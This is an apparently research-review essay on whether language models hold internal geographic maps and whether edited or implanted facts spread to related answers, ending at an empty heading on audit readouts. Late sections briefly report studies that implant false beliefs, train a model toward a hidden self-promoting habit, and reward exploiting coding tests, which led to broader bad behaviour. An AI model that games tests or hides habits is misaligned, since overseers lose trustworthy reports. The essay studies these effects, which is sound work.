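A linear probe should predict latitude well even if the model represents places on a perfect globe, because a place's height above the plane of the equator rises almost in proportion to its latitude except near the poles. Yet with Europe held out, the probe on Llama-2 had a median latitude error of 34 degrees, even though Asia and North America have many places equally far north. The probe had probably learned to use regional features instead of a single direction for north. The model may have no such direction, or the regional features may have been easier for the probe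 to use.

### Strengthening one match at a time

Probes, however well tested, can't show which structure later computation uses. Williams proposes the test mentioned in the first section, which changes the match with each structure separately. An experimenter would adjust the activations at one layer so that the relations among them fit the real world more closely, then measure how much the model's performance improves. In a separate run, the experimenter would make the activations fit word statistics more closely. The model should be using the correspondence that helps performance more when strengthened, or harms it more when weakened.

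For a fair comparison, the two adjustments need a common scale, for example by changing the activations by the same total amount in both runs. Each adjustment must also improve the match with one structure, geography or word statistics, while keeping the match with the other fixed. This is possible only because the two structures differ for some places.

Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the model's task. Williams infers that task from the model's training history, as Shea does for animals from the history of their behaviour. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that flies past, and this habit lasted because such things were usually food. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed, even though it behaved normally for a frog.

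In its first stage of training, a language model is trained to predict the next word in a text. In Williams's example, where Poland quietly moves its capital to Kraków, this training would still reward "Warsaw" and penalise "Kraków", because people would still be writing "Warsaw". Many chat models go through a further stage in which people rate their answers for honesty and helpfulness, so an answer can score badly because it is false. Williams therefore measures success by likely words for a model that has had only the first stage, and by truth for one that has also had the second. However, raters who hadn't heard about the move would also reward "Warsaw", so their ratings favour true answers only as far as the raters know the truth.

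The task still doesn't determine which structure a model uses. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict words might represent the true facts and then adjust its answer. Suppose it is continuing a story in which a boy who is bad at geography names the capital of Australia. It might first represent the capital, Canberra, and then output "Sydney" because the boy would probably get it wrong. Bringing the model's internal state closer to the facts could improve or worsen its prediction in this one story, so the experimenter has to measure success over many different texts.

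Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) had already run part of such a test in *More than Correlation*. They gave GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of". They trained a probe to read coordinates from the twelfth layer. Then they changed the activations for the city's name in 80 small steps, moving the probe's reading either towards the true location or away from it, and let the remaining layers complete the sentence.

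Moving towards the true location raised the share of correct countries by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving away reduced the share to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could improve its accuracy only slightly, but removing the information greatly reduced it.

The harm could also have come from a general disruption of the network's computation, because nothing in the procedure keeps the activations within their normal range during the 80 steps away from the truth. Chen and colleagues report a control with random changes only for a different task, in which a separate classifier named the country from GPT-Neo's final activations. Random changes had no effect there, but this control is easy to pass because activations have so many dimensions that a random change barely changes them along any particular direction.

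Their most informative result comes from the same classifier, when they moved the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, although not by enough to change the answer. General damage would not produce such an orderly shift. But Argentina and Brazil are closely associated in text as well as geographically close, so moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires in a space of word associations might have the same effect.

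Williams raises two objections to treating this as evidence for geography. The first is that Chen and colleagues measured success by the true countries, although their models had learned only to predict words. This probably matters little here, because the most likely word after "Tokyo is located in the country of" is also the true one. The second, more serious objection is that they changed only the match with geography and did not test word statistics for comparison.

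A probe on word vectors could supply the missing half of the comparison, because it gives each city a location based on word statistics alone. Barenholtz's median errors show that this location is often more than 2,400 kilometres from the true one. An experimenter could push a city's activations towards each of the two locations by the same amount and see which push improves the model's predictions more. The most useful cities would be those whose two locations are far apart.

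### Where text and geography disagree

Williams suggests Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos as two pairs for which geography and word statistics differ. Each country probably appears in text more often with its largest city than with its capital. Darwin, on Australia's northern coast, is another example, based on distance. Its nearest foreign capital is Dili, in East Timor.

| Question | Answer from the facts | Answer from association |
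|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney |
| What is the capital of Nigeria? | Abuja | Lagos |
| Is Darwin nearer to Dili or to Sydney? | Dili | Sydney |

The distances follow from the cities' coordinates. Darwin is at about 12.5° south and 130.8° east, Dili at 8.6° south and 125.6° east, and Sydney at 33.9° south and 151.2° east. For two places with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ whose latitudes differ by Δφ and longitudes by Δλ, the distance over the surface of a globe of radius R is

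d = 2R × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2) ).

With R = 6,371 kilometres, this gives about 720 kilometres from Darwin to Dili and 3,150 from Darwin to Sydney.

A language model could name every capital correctly without an internal map, because the question doesn't involve location. Answering "Canberra" does show that the model isn't simply naming the city most strongly associated with Australia. But many texts state that Canberra is the capital, so the model could still rely on more detailed word statistics, namely which word follows "the capital of Australia is".

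The question about Darwin does involve location, and fewer texts are likely to answer it outright. A wrong answer would be strong evidence that the model doesn't compare distances using an accurate map. A right answer would be some evidence against simple association between cities, though the comparison might have appeared in the model's training data. An experimenter could reduce that risk by asking about hundreds of similar triples, most too obscure for anyone to have compared in writing.

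Some pairs of neighbouring cities across a border can't be used to tell whether a model follows geography or word statistics. Copenhagen and Malmö are in different countries, but Liétard and colleagues note that people often write about the bridge between them, so the two cities are close together in both.

Comparing the activations for Darwin, Dili and Sydney directly would be a worse test than asking the model about distances. Liétard and colleagues found that, in every model they tested, cities in the same country had more similar vectors on average than cities in different countries. In word2vec, the average similarity was 0.51 within countries and 0.24 between them. Darwin's vector might therefore be closer to Sydney's than to Dili's because both cities are Australian, even if another part of the activations encoded Darwin's location accurately and the model used that part to estimate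 distances.

The tests described so far do not establish whether the representations follow geography or word statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark's test with missing countries and Barenholtz's measurements within countries can only distinguish a list of countries from a more detailed structure. Williams uses Sydney and Lagos to show that the modulation test is possible, but reports no results for them. Barenholtz recommends testing items whose location differs from what their names and neighbouring words suggest, but leaves this to future work.

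An invented town could help test whether a model relies on geography or word statistics. A prompt could describe a place called Ashford Green, with a cricket club and a row of Victorian cottages, and put it at 35 degrees south and 62 degrees west, which is in Argentina. When asked about the weather there in July, a model that relies on the name and the cricket club should describe an English summer, and one that uses the coordinates should describe winter. The model could still answer "winter" without an internal map if it had learned to associate "degrees south" with winter in July. A question about the nearest large city would be harder to answer with a word association like this, because the model would have to combine both coordinates.

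## Do tasks about the same cities share one internal map?

Word associations complicate any test with named places, even invented ones, since a town called Ashford Green sounds English wherever a prompt puts it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoids this by training small transformers on a world whose cities have only random numbers for names. The training text comes from the cities' coordinates alone, so a model can learn where a city is only from its geometric relations to other cities. A model could still have one map for every kind of question or a separate map for each.

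### Seven tasks about numbered cities

Park took 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and placed them on a flat plane, with coordinates equal to ten times their longitude and latitude in degrees. The training text was questions and answers from seven tasks, with a million lines for each.

| Task | Answer |
|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between two cities |
| Angle | Angle formed by three cities |
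| Triangle area | Area between three cities |
| Perimeter | Length of the outline around several cities |
| Compass | One of eight directions between two cities |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the area enclosed by others |
| Crossing | Whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross |

A typical line gives 769 as the distance between cities 865 and 4879. The coordinates themselves never appear in the text.

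Park first trained a separate model on each task, and the activations for the cities formed different shapes, such as threads in the distance model and a sheet in the angle model. To compare two models, Park calculated how similar the activations for each pair of cities were in each model, then scored how well the two patterns of similarity matched, with 1 for a perfect match. Excluding crossing, which no model learned when trained on it alone, models trained on different single tasks scored as low as 0.48. Models trained on two tasks scored above 0.84 with one another, even when they had no task in common.

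The activations of a model trained on all seven tasks formed a recognisable world map along their two main directions of variation, without a trained probe. According to *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a short study of the same world, models trained on one task also contain such a map, but it accounts for less of the variation in their activations.

### How a new city separates one map from several

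The picture of a world map suggests that all seven tasks use it, but they might not. Suppose the model computes one state z(c) for each city c and answers every question from it. Alternatively, it might compute a separate state z_k(c) for each task k. If every separate state is accurate, then for each task there is an invertible function h_k such that

z_k(c) = h_k(z(c)) for all 5,075 cities.

The two kinds of model then give the same answers to every question in the training text. A probe that finds one good map doesn't rule out other maps, because it finds only the directions that best predict the coordinates.

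A new city can distinguish the two possibilities if the model learns about it through one task and then has to answer questions about it in another. For example, a city at 35° west and 35° north, in the middle of the Atlantic, would be about 260 units from Lisbon, 395 from New York and 270 from Dakar on Park's plane. The distances to Lisbon and New York fit two points, the city's location and another about nine degrees north of it. The northern point is about 340 units from Dakar, so the distance to Dakar rules it out.

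These three distances therefore fix the city's position. If the model learns them by placing the city on a shared map, it should also be able to answer that Lisbon lies to the east, even if no training line gave a direction. If it has separate maps for distance and direction, it could get all three distances right and still do no better than guessing on the direction.

### Teaching a model about Atlantis

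Park invented 100 cities scattered around that point in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on them. Each fine-tuning set had 100,000 lines from one task, each with at least one Atlantis city. Park added 20,000 lines from the original training text to limit forgetting, and 256 lines without Atlantis cities from each task to keep the other tasks in use.

Park then tested the model on Atlantis in each task. For tasks with numerical answers, let e₀ be the error on Atlantis before fine-tuning, e the error afterwards and e₁ the original model's error on ordinary cities. The score is

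log(e₀/e) / log(e₀/e₁).

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the model handles Atlantis as well as it handled ordinary cities. For example, if the error falls from 1,000 to 100 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the score is 0.5.

Learning about Atlantis through angles substantially improved the model's answers in the other tasks, but learning about it through distances improved only the distance answers. Its perimeter answers did not improve, even though a perimeter is a sum of distances.

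Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well on every test as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance consistently did worse than expected, even though they contained all the same lines from the other task, so the distance data had cancelled some of the other data's benefit.

Park trained a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to find where the models had placed the new cities of Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large in models fine-tuned on pairs of tasks that included distance as in models fine-tuned on pairs without it. This is better evidence about the model than Barenholtz's test with missing continents, where the probe had to extrapolate beyond its training data. Atlantis lies between the Americas and Europe, so the probe didn't have to extrapolate, and the same method located it fairly well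 after fine-tuning on angles and compass directions.

Atlantis's location in the middle of an ocean doesn't explain this result. When Park trained another model with Atlantis in the training text from the start, the probe located the new cities as accurately as any others. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the new model learned about Atlantis through all seven tasks. But a probe could also read the coordinates accurately from the activations of models that Park trained from scratch on distances alone. A network can therefore learn where cities are from distances, at least when it learns about all of them together.

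Too little capacity is also an unlikely cause, since a model with about four times as many parameters had the same problem with distance. Park suggests that training on distances stores the new cities in parts of the activation space that the other tasks don't use.

### The same training with 278 random seeds

Chance also affects what kind of map a model develops. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) reported results from 278 models of a similar world with 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They all predicted the training text about equally well, with final pretraining losses within a 5 per cent band.

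Yang and Park fine-tuned each model on a new task: finding the signed angle between two lines, one running from a first city to a second and the other from a third to a fourth. In every fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test questions combined cities from both regions.

Such questions test whether a model's maps of the two regions fit together. Suppose its map of the Americas is accurate but its map of the rest of the world is rotated by 30 degrees. Angles between two lines in the same region are still right, because both lines are rotated by the same amount. But if one line is in the Americas and the other is in Europe, the angle is off by 30 degrees. Fine-tuning on questions within each region can't correct this error, because the error doesn't affect those answers.

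An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing would be right 6 per cent of the time, and always giving the most common angle 10 per cent. The median accuracy on new questions within a region was 89 per cent, but on questions that combined the regions, the models' best accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only 62 of the 278 models exceeded 20.5 per cent, a threshold that Yang and Park set just above the best result from models whose training never put the two regions in the same line.

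The differences came mostly from pretraining. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 of the models with ten different seeds each, the pretraining seed explained about 74 per cent of the variance in the results.

### What predicts success across regions

Pretraining loss only weakly predicted which models would succeed (r = −0.41). Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 30 per cent. Measures of the map's geometry were worse predictors, with correlations no stronger than 0.16. One of these measures was how well a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates, so a map that is easy to decode does not necessarily help the model learn a new task.

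The best predictor was whether the answer to the new task was already present before fine-tuning. Yang and Park gave each pretrained model signed-angle questions, all within a region, and trained a linear probe to read the angle from the activations just before the answer. The 10% of models with the highest probe scores included 7 of the 15 best, more than chance would explain but fewer than half. Unlike the geometric measures, which describe only the cities' individual positions, this probe measures what the network computes from several cities together.

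After ordinary fine-tuning, the probe's score correlated only moderately with accuracy across regions (r = 0.32). The correlation rose to 0.64 when Yang and Park penalised changes to activations in the fifth layer, from which they read the cities' representations. Under this penalty, models with poor representations often failed to learn the task even within the regions. Ordinary fine-tuning had let these models learn the task by changing their representations, so high accuracy within a region was weak evidence about the map they had started with.

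Yang and Park also tested whether the representation causes the difference. In a separate version of the setup, they added each city's true coordinates to the activations throughout training. Accuracy across regions rose from 17 to 90 per cent, but stayed at 17 when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. A correct map is therefore enough for the network to learn the task well.

They then tried to transfer a map from one of the best models to poor ones. In one version, they trained the poor model to reproduce the good model's activations in the fifth layer. In another, they trained it to reproduce the good model's predictions. The table shows accuracy across regions after fine-tuning, in per cent.

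| Model before the transfer | No transfer | Predictions copied | Activations copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poor model | 9.6 | 7.3 | 28.0 |
| Second poor model | 7.5 | 7.3 | 27.1 |
| Model whose training lines never combined the regions | 8.0 | 7.8 | 32.0 |

Copying the predictions brought the poor models' outputs closer to the good model's but did not help them learn the new task. So two models can behave almost alike on the original tasks even though their representations differ greatly in how well they support learning a new one.

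The model in the last row is a counterpart to the one that learned about Atlantis late. Yang and Park also took models pretrained with the regions kept apart and trained them further on all seven original tasks, using lines that combined the regions. These lines supplied the missing relations, but none of the 25 fine-tuning runs exceeded the threshold, so the late training did not join the two maps.

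### Using a map and updating it

A network makes a prediction in a forward pass, from input to output. Training uses a backward pass to calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error. Park warns that a network can use one shared map in the forward pass even if the weight changes from the backward pass don't update that map. The same difficulty arose when researchers used fine-tuning to infer whether orbit predictors had learned forces.

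Two explanations therefore fit the distance result, in which the distance answers improve and the others don't. Distance questions may have had their own map in the original model, so that teaching distances updated only that map. Or all seven tasks may have used one map, and fine-tuning corrected the distances in another way, such as by changing how the network processes the 100 new numbers in distance questions.

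Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the choice of weights to train can decide whether learning carries over. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between known cities and a city with a code name such as "City 12345", then asked for the city's real name and other facts about it. When they trained small add-ons in every layer, almost nothing carried over. When the hidden city was Tokyo, training an add-on in a single middle layer produced some carry-over, and so did learning one vector to add wherever the code name appeared. The original model was the same each time, so training every layer can't have failed because the model lacked a usable representation of Tokyo.

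Learning from distances can also transfer well to other tasks. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions for five cities hidden behind code names, and the model then named the right city 56 per cent of the time. But each code name stood for a city the model had already learned about, such as Paris, so fine-tuning could link the code name to an existing representation. Park's model had no existing representation of Atlantis.

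The angle result makes it very unlikely that Park's original model had seven entirely separate maps. The fine-tuning text contained no compass or distance questions about Atlantis, so any improvement in those answers had to come from training on the angle questions. The computations for compass directions and distances must therefore depend on at least part of what that training changed. They probably did before fine-tuning too, since the new text contained no examples of how to use what the model learned from the angle questions in those tasks.

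Even if training on angles improves distance answers, the two tasks may not share everything. Distance questions could use the shared map and also a second store of information that angle questions don't use. Angle training would then update the shared map and improve the distance answers, while distance training might update only the second store. This would explain why learning carries over from angles to distances but not back.

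An experimenter could find out what the original model shares by changing the map directly rather than through training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, did something similar with a one-layer network that had memorised random facts about 4,096 subjects. They froze the network's processing layers, drew new random facts, and calculated a vector for each subject that would encode its new facts in the same way as the old ones. With these vectors, the frozen layers answered many questions about the new facts correctly.

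In Park's original model, one could shift the activations for Lisbon along the map's east–west direction until a probe placed it ten degrees further west. On Park's plane, this would reduce Lisbon's distance from New York from about 650 to about 550. If the model uses the shared map to answer distance questions, its answer should fall to about 550. If it uses only a separate store for them, its answer should stay near 650 while its answers about angles involving Lisbon change. An answer in between would suggest that it uses both. Park reports no such intervention.

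## Do a model's other answers follow an edited fact?

With an ordinary language model, changing a fact and asking about its consequences is simpler than shifting Lisbon inside the network, which requires first finding the direction that encodes its position. Suppose the model learns that Poland's capital is now Kraków, an example Williams used to discuss what counts as success for a language model. One kind of model answers questions about the capital by retrieving which city it is, then using what it has stored about that city. Another kind has a separate association for each question, including one that links Poland's capital directly with being north of Łódź. Both kinds give the same answers as long as the capital is Warsaw.

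### Choosing the questions

After the edit, the first kind of model should use Kraków wherever it used Warsaw. The second should keep its old answer to every question except the edited one. Let a(q) be the right answer to question q if the capital is Warsaw, and a′(q) the right answer if it is Kraków. The question separates the two kinds of model only if

a(q) ≠ a′(q).

If the edit moves Poland's capital from Warsaw to Kraków, the right answer to whether the capital lies north of Łódź changes from yes to no, because Warsaw is at 52.2° north, Łódź at 51.8° and Kraków at 50.1°. Any other city between the latitudes of Kraków and Warsaw would work as well, such as Lublin at 51.2°. Gdańsk, at 54.4°, is north of both capitals, so the answer would be no either way. Asking which river runs through the capital wouldn't help either, because the Vistula runs through both cities.

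The edit must also determine the new answer to the test question. If the edit makes Kraków the capital of Poland, a model could still reasonably say that the Polish parliament meets in Warsaw, since the Dutch parliament meets in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam. The right answer also shouldn't be "Kraków", which a model might give just because the edit made that word more likely in any sentence about Poland.

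Questions whose answers should stay the same after the edit show whether the model knows the facts it has to combine, and whether the edit changed more than it should have.

| Question | Capital is Warsaw | Capital is Kraków |
|---|---|---|
| Is Poland's capital north of Łódź? | Yes | No |
| Is Poland's capital nearer to Prague than to Vilnius? | No | Yes |
| Is Kraków north of Łódź? | No | No |
| Is Warsaw north of Łódź? | Yes | Yes |
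| Is Hungary's capital north of Szeged? | Yes | Yes |

The first two answers change in opposite directions, so a model can't pass by answering "no" more often after the edit. If the model now puts Kraków north of Łódź, the edit has changed where it places the city instead of which city it treats as the capital. The question about Hungary has the same form as the first one, but the edit didn't change that country's capital.

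### Prompt, documents or weights

Stating in the prompt that Kraków is Poland's capital leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the model then places the capital south of Łódź, this shows that it can combine a new premise with what it has stored about Kraków. But it may normally answer from a direct association, and work out the consequences only because the prompt contradicts that association.

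If a model is trained on documents that assume the new fact, its weights change, so the question no longer has to mention the move. However, the documents may also state the fact's consequences. If one describes ministers travelling south from Łódź to the new capital, the model can learn the tested answer as another separate association.

A weight edit adjusts selected weights until the model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Kraków". The model isn't trained on any text that states the consequences of this change. If it now places the capital south of Łódź, and its answers to unrelated questions haven't changed, it probably normally uses the edited association to answer such questions. If it doesn't place the capital there, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may have changed the wrong association or damaged something else.

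With any of these edits, a model that reasons in writing can write that the capital is Kraków and then compare latitudes. Asking for an immediate answer shows whether it can connect the facts without writing out the intermediate step.

### Weight edits and implied facts

Early tests of weight edits mainly measured whether a model had adopted the new fact and retained unrelated ones. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) also tested the facts that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, includes 2,000 facts recently added to the database Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones.

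Each edit comes with up to six kinds of test, five of which can be illustrated with the Kraków example. The model may have to reverse the relation (which country has Kraków as its capital?), use the new capital to answer a further question (which province is Poland's capital in?), or first work out that the question is about Poland (what is the capital of the country where Gdańsk lies?). It should also apply the edit when the question calls Poland by another name, and leave other facts about Poland, such as its currency, unchanged. The sixth kind covers relations with several right answers, such as siblings, where adding one answer should not remove the others.

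Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had worked and test questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, three weight-editing methods averaged only 38 to 66 per cent on these questions across models.

Asking for an edited fact in other words tests one explanation, that the edit changed only the answer to a particular wording. When questions used another name for the subject, accuracy was at least 86.8 per cent. But after edits with one method, ROME, the model GPT-J correctly drew logical consequences, such as reversed relations, in only 5.5 per cent of cases for popular subjects.

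These low scores still aren't clear evidence for separate associations, because many answers that should have stayed the same also changed. After ROME edits to GPT-2, accuracy was about 38 per cent both on questions that continued from the new fact and on questions about other facts about the subject that should not have changed. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edits.

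The wrong answers are also evidence against separate associations. A model with separate associations should repeat its old answer, but that happened in only 20 to 27 per cent of a sample of failures after ROME edits. In the rest, the model declined to answer or produced something else. The sample may have included questions whose old answer was still right, so the share of repeated answers could be higher for implied facts alone.

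Stating the edit in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better than editing the weights. The language model LLaMA averaged 82.5 per cent on false facts about random subjects when the prompt stated the edit, and 48.7 per cent after ROME edits. The same model could often draw the inference from a prompt, so many of the weight edits' failures can't be due to an inability to draw it.

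A weight edit may also be in the wrong layer. For example, a model asked which country has the world's tallest building may identify the building only after the edited layer has run, which is too late to use an edit to the building's location. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests edits to either the first or the second step of such questions in GPT-J. It also writes the same edit into several layers, but stops at six because the model's language then clearly gets worse.

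### An edit that breaks a learned ring

In ordinary language models, it is hard to say which facts an edit should affect. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) used a synthetic world where this can be calculated exactly. The same 2,048 entities were arranged in three rings, in a different random order in each. Each fact named the entity one to four places away from another in either direction. A small transformer learned these facts from random walks through the rings and recalled 94 to 99 per cent of them. It was nearly as accurate on relations that it had to infer from their opposites, and its activations formed a ring in the right order.

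Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace one neighbour with a wrong one. They measured the distortion of the internal ring by

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖,

where D contains the distances between the representations of all pairs of entities before the edit, D* contains them afterwards, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a table of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The table shows the results for a ring that the edit should not have affected.

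| Places between old and new neighbour | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

The edit damaged the edited ring about as much as the others. The unrelated rings should have survived if the network had either stored every fact separately or updated the edited ring coherently. The damage shows that the facts share weights and representations, but not that the network derives one fact from another. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average.

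The false facts may do some of their damage because they are inconsistent with the rest of the ring. Changing one neighbour contradicts the facts about neighbours two, three and four places away, so the ring can't be consistent unless many other facts change too. Moving Poland's capital doesn't have this problem, because countries do move their capitals and every city can stay where it is.

The same thing happened with the months of the year in Llama 3 8B. Nishi and colleagues tested edits that were off by one, two or three months, with 36 edits for each. For example, one edit that was off by one month gave August instead of September as the month eight months after January. The further off the edits were, the more they distorted the model's internal circle of months and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

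This suggests comparing a long move of the capital with a short one. Radom is about 90 kilometres from Warsaw and Kraków is about 250, but both are south of Łódź. If damage grows with distance on a map as it does on a ring, moving the capital to Radom should change the answer about Łódź and do less damage elsewhere than moving it to Kraków.

### Documents about a false world

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared all three kinds of edit on 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the prompt edit, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the best. For the weight edit, they broke each fact into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit. For the document edit, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts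 that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The experimenters asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the experimenters left out ambiguous answers.

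Prompting a model and training it on documents both affected its other answers for most edited facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, even with many more rewordings of each claim. The prompted model often abandoned the claim when told to rely on its own judgement or when another model argued against it. The model trained on documents usually kept its claims, except for the least plausible ones.

This is good evidence that the model used the implanted facts widely, but weaker evidence that it connected them with other facts by itself. Each set of documents started from a long description of a world where the false fact held, including some of its consequences. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions produced them. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved those to indirect ones. They conclude that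 varied documents force the model to integrate the fact, but varied documents may also state more of its consequences. An experimenter could separate these explanations by removing every document that mentions a tested consequence and training the model again.

In smaller models, an implanted fact doesn't always affect related ones. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained two Llama 3 models on documents supporting three implausible claims, then used a probe to estimate the probability each model assigned to various statements. The table shows how much these probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

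| Claim in the documents | Model size (parameters) | The claim itself | Statements it makes likelier | Negations of those statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baking instructions | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Wrong baking instructions | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| A new dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
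| Arithmetic depends on location | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The smaller model changed its estimates for related statements more consistently, but it also changed them for unrelated statements, so this is weak evidence that its internal model connects related facts. The larger model mostly left its estimates for unrelated statements unchanged, but its estimates for related statements clearly changed only when the edited claim was about arithmetic. Some of the related statements also didn't strictly follow from the edited claim. For example, a new dwarf planet makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula, but doesn't imply it. A model could treat the planet as real and reasonably leave its estimate for the curricula statement unchanged.

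Training on documents can also make a model more credulous in general. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing a model with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself. Before training, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3 per cent chance of being real. Afterwards it gave 53 per cent, although the documents were not about the company. The figure for Harry Potter rose from 1 to 55 per cent.

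A model that has become this credulous might accept a claim that follows from the move to Kraków without having inferred it, so an experimenter should also ask about claims that don't follow, such as that Hungary has moved its capital to Debrecen. Nutter and colleagues reduced the problem by training a version of the model that had not yet learned to be an assistant, then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. For five false facts, this prevented 73 per cent of the increase in belief in other made-up things, but belief in the facts themselves was somewhat weaker (82 rather than 93 per cent).

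Even a fact that passes tests like these may not guide what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in coding tests as acceptable. The model defended this view when challenged and applied it in related contexts. But when later training rewarded such exploits, the model still picked up broader bad behaviour, which Jose and Stastny had expected the new view to prevent. Other documents, which linked the exploits with ethical views that the model didn't already connect with them, did steer later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more predictably than they can override one. Moving Poland's capital overrides an existing association, so it may be a harder case than inventing a country.

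### Belief, pretence and compliance

A model may also fail because it treats the new capital as fiction and answers from real-world facts. To test this, an experimenter can ask each question with and without an instruction to answer as if the premise were true. If the model gives the answer for Kraków only with the instruction, it could connect the facts but did not apply the premise without being told to.

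As a comparison, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The models trained on documents did better under that instruction, so they probably weren't just pretending. Still, a model can accept a fact in one context and reject it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that role-playing and changes of context remain a concern for any belief implanted with documents.

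Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of document training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt, aiming to make the model treat any new fact placed there as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts the model had not trained on, the share of answers showing belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

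The original model's low score doesn't mean that it couldn't use a premise. In a smaller comparison, it acted on the fact in 30 per cent of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent. An answer that begins "according to the prompt" fails a test of belief, but it can pass a test of whether the model connects facts.

One of their false facts also changes a country's capital, making New York City the capital of Canada and placing it in the Himalayas. They asked how high above sea level Canada's capital is, and which national capital in North America is the highest. The answers to both questions depend on whether the capital is Ottawa or New York City. But the false fact already states that the new capital is in the mountains, whereas in the Kraków example the model has to supply the latitudes itself.

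To check for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger translated the model's intermediate activations into words and counted those related to falsehood, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The original model's activations yielded many more of these words when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The model trained on documents yielded about as few for false facts as for true ones. The check matters most for a further version of the model, which they had rewarded for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This version might have answered as it did only because it had learned to hide the source, but its activations also gave no sign that it treated the facts as false.

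### Missing inferences

A model may accept that Kraków is the capital and still get the question about Łódź wrong because it can't compare the two cities. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides answering a counterfactual question into these two steps: recognising that the premise has changed and working out what follows.

The usual control is to check that the model can answer the same kind of question without the edit. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) removed every case in which either of two models failed on one of the separate steps or on the whole question before the edit. It also reports that many edits in the existing data set broke basic rules of space or time, such as one that placed Germany in Africa. Resistance to such an edit may be evidence that a model's facts are connected, since many of them contradict the edit.

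As with the distances from Darwin, a model may get the unedited question right by recalling a comparison it has read. *MemoReason* (2026) offers a stricter control by pairing a factual document with a fictitious one made from the same template. Both need the same reasoning, but the model can't have memorised the answers to the fictitious one. For the edit that makes Kraków the capital of Poland, the fictitious document could describe an invented country with three cities, give their latitudes, and say that the capital has moved from the northernmost to the southernmost. A model that says the new capital is south of the middle city can make the inference. If it still places Poland's capital north of Łódź after the edit, the error isn't due to an inability to make that inference, provided that the model also knows the latitudes of Kraków and Łódź.

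## Does an audit readout follow the facts or an observer's beliefs?

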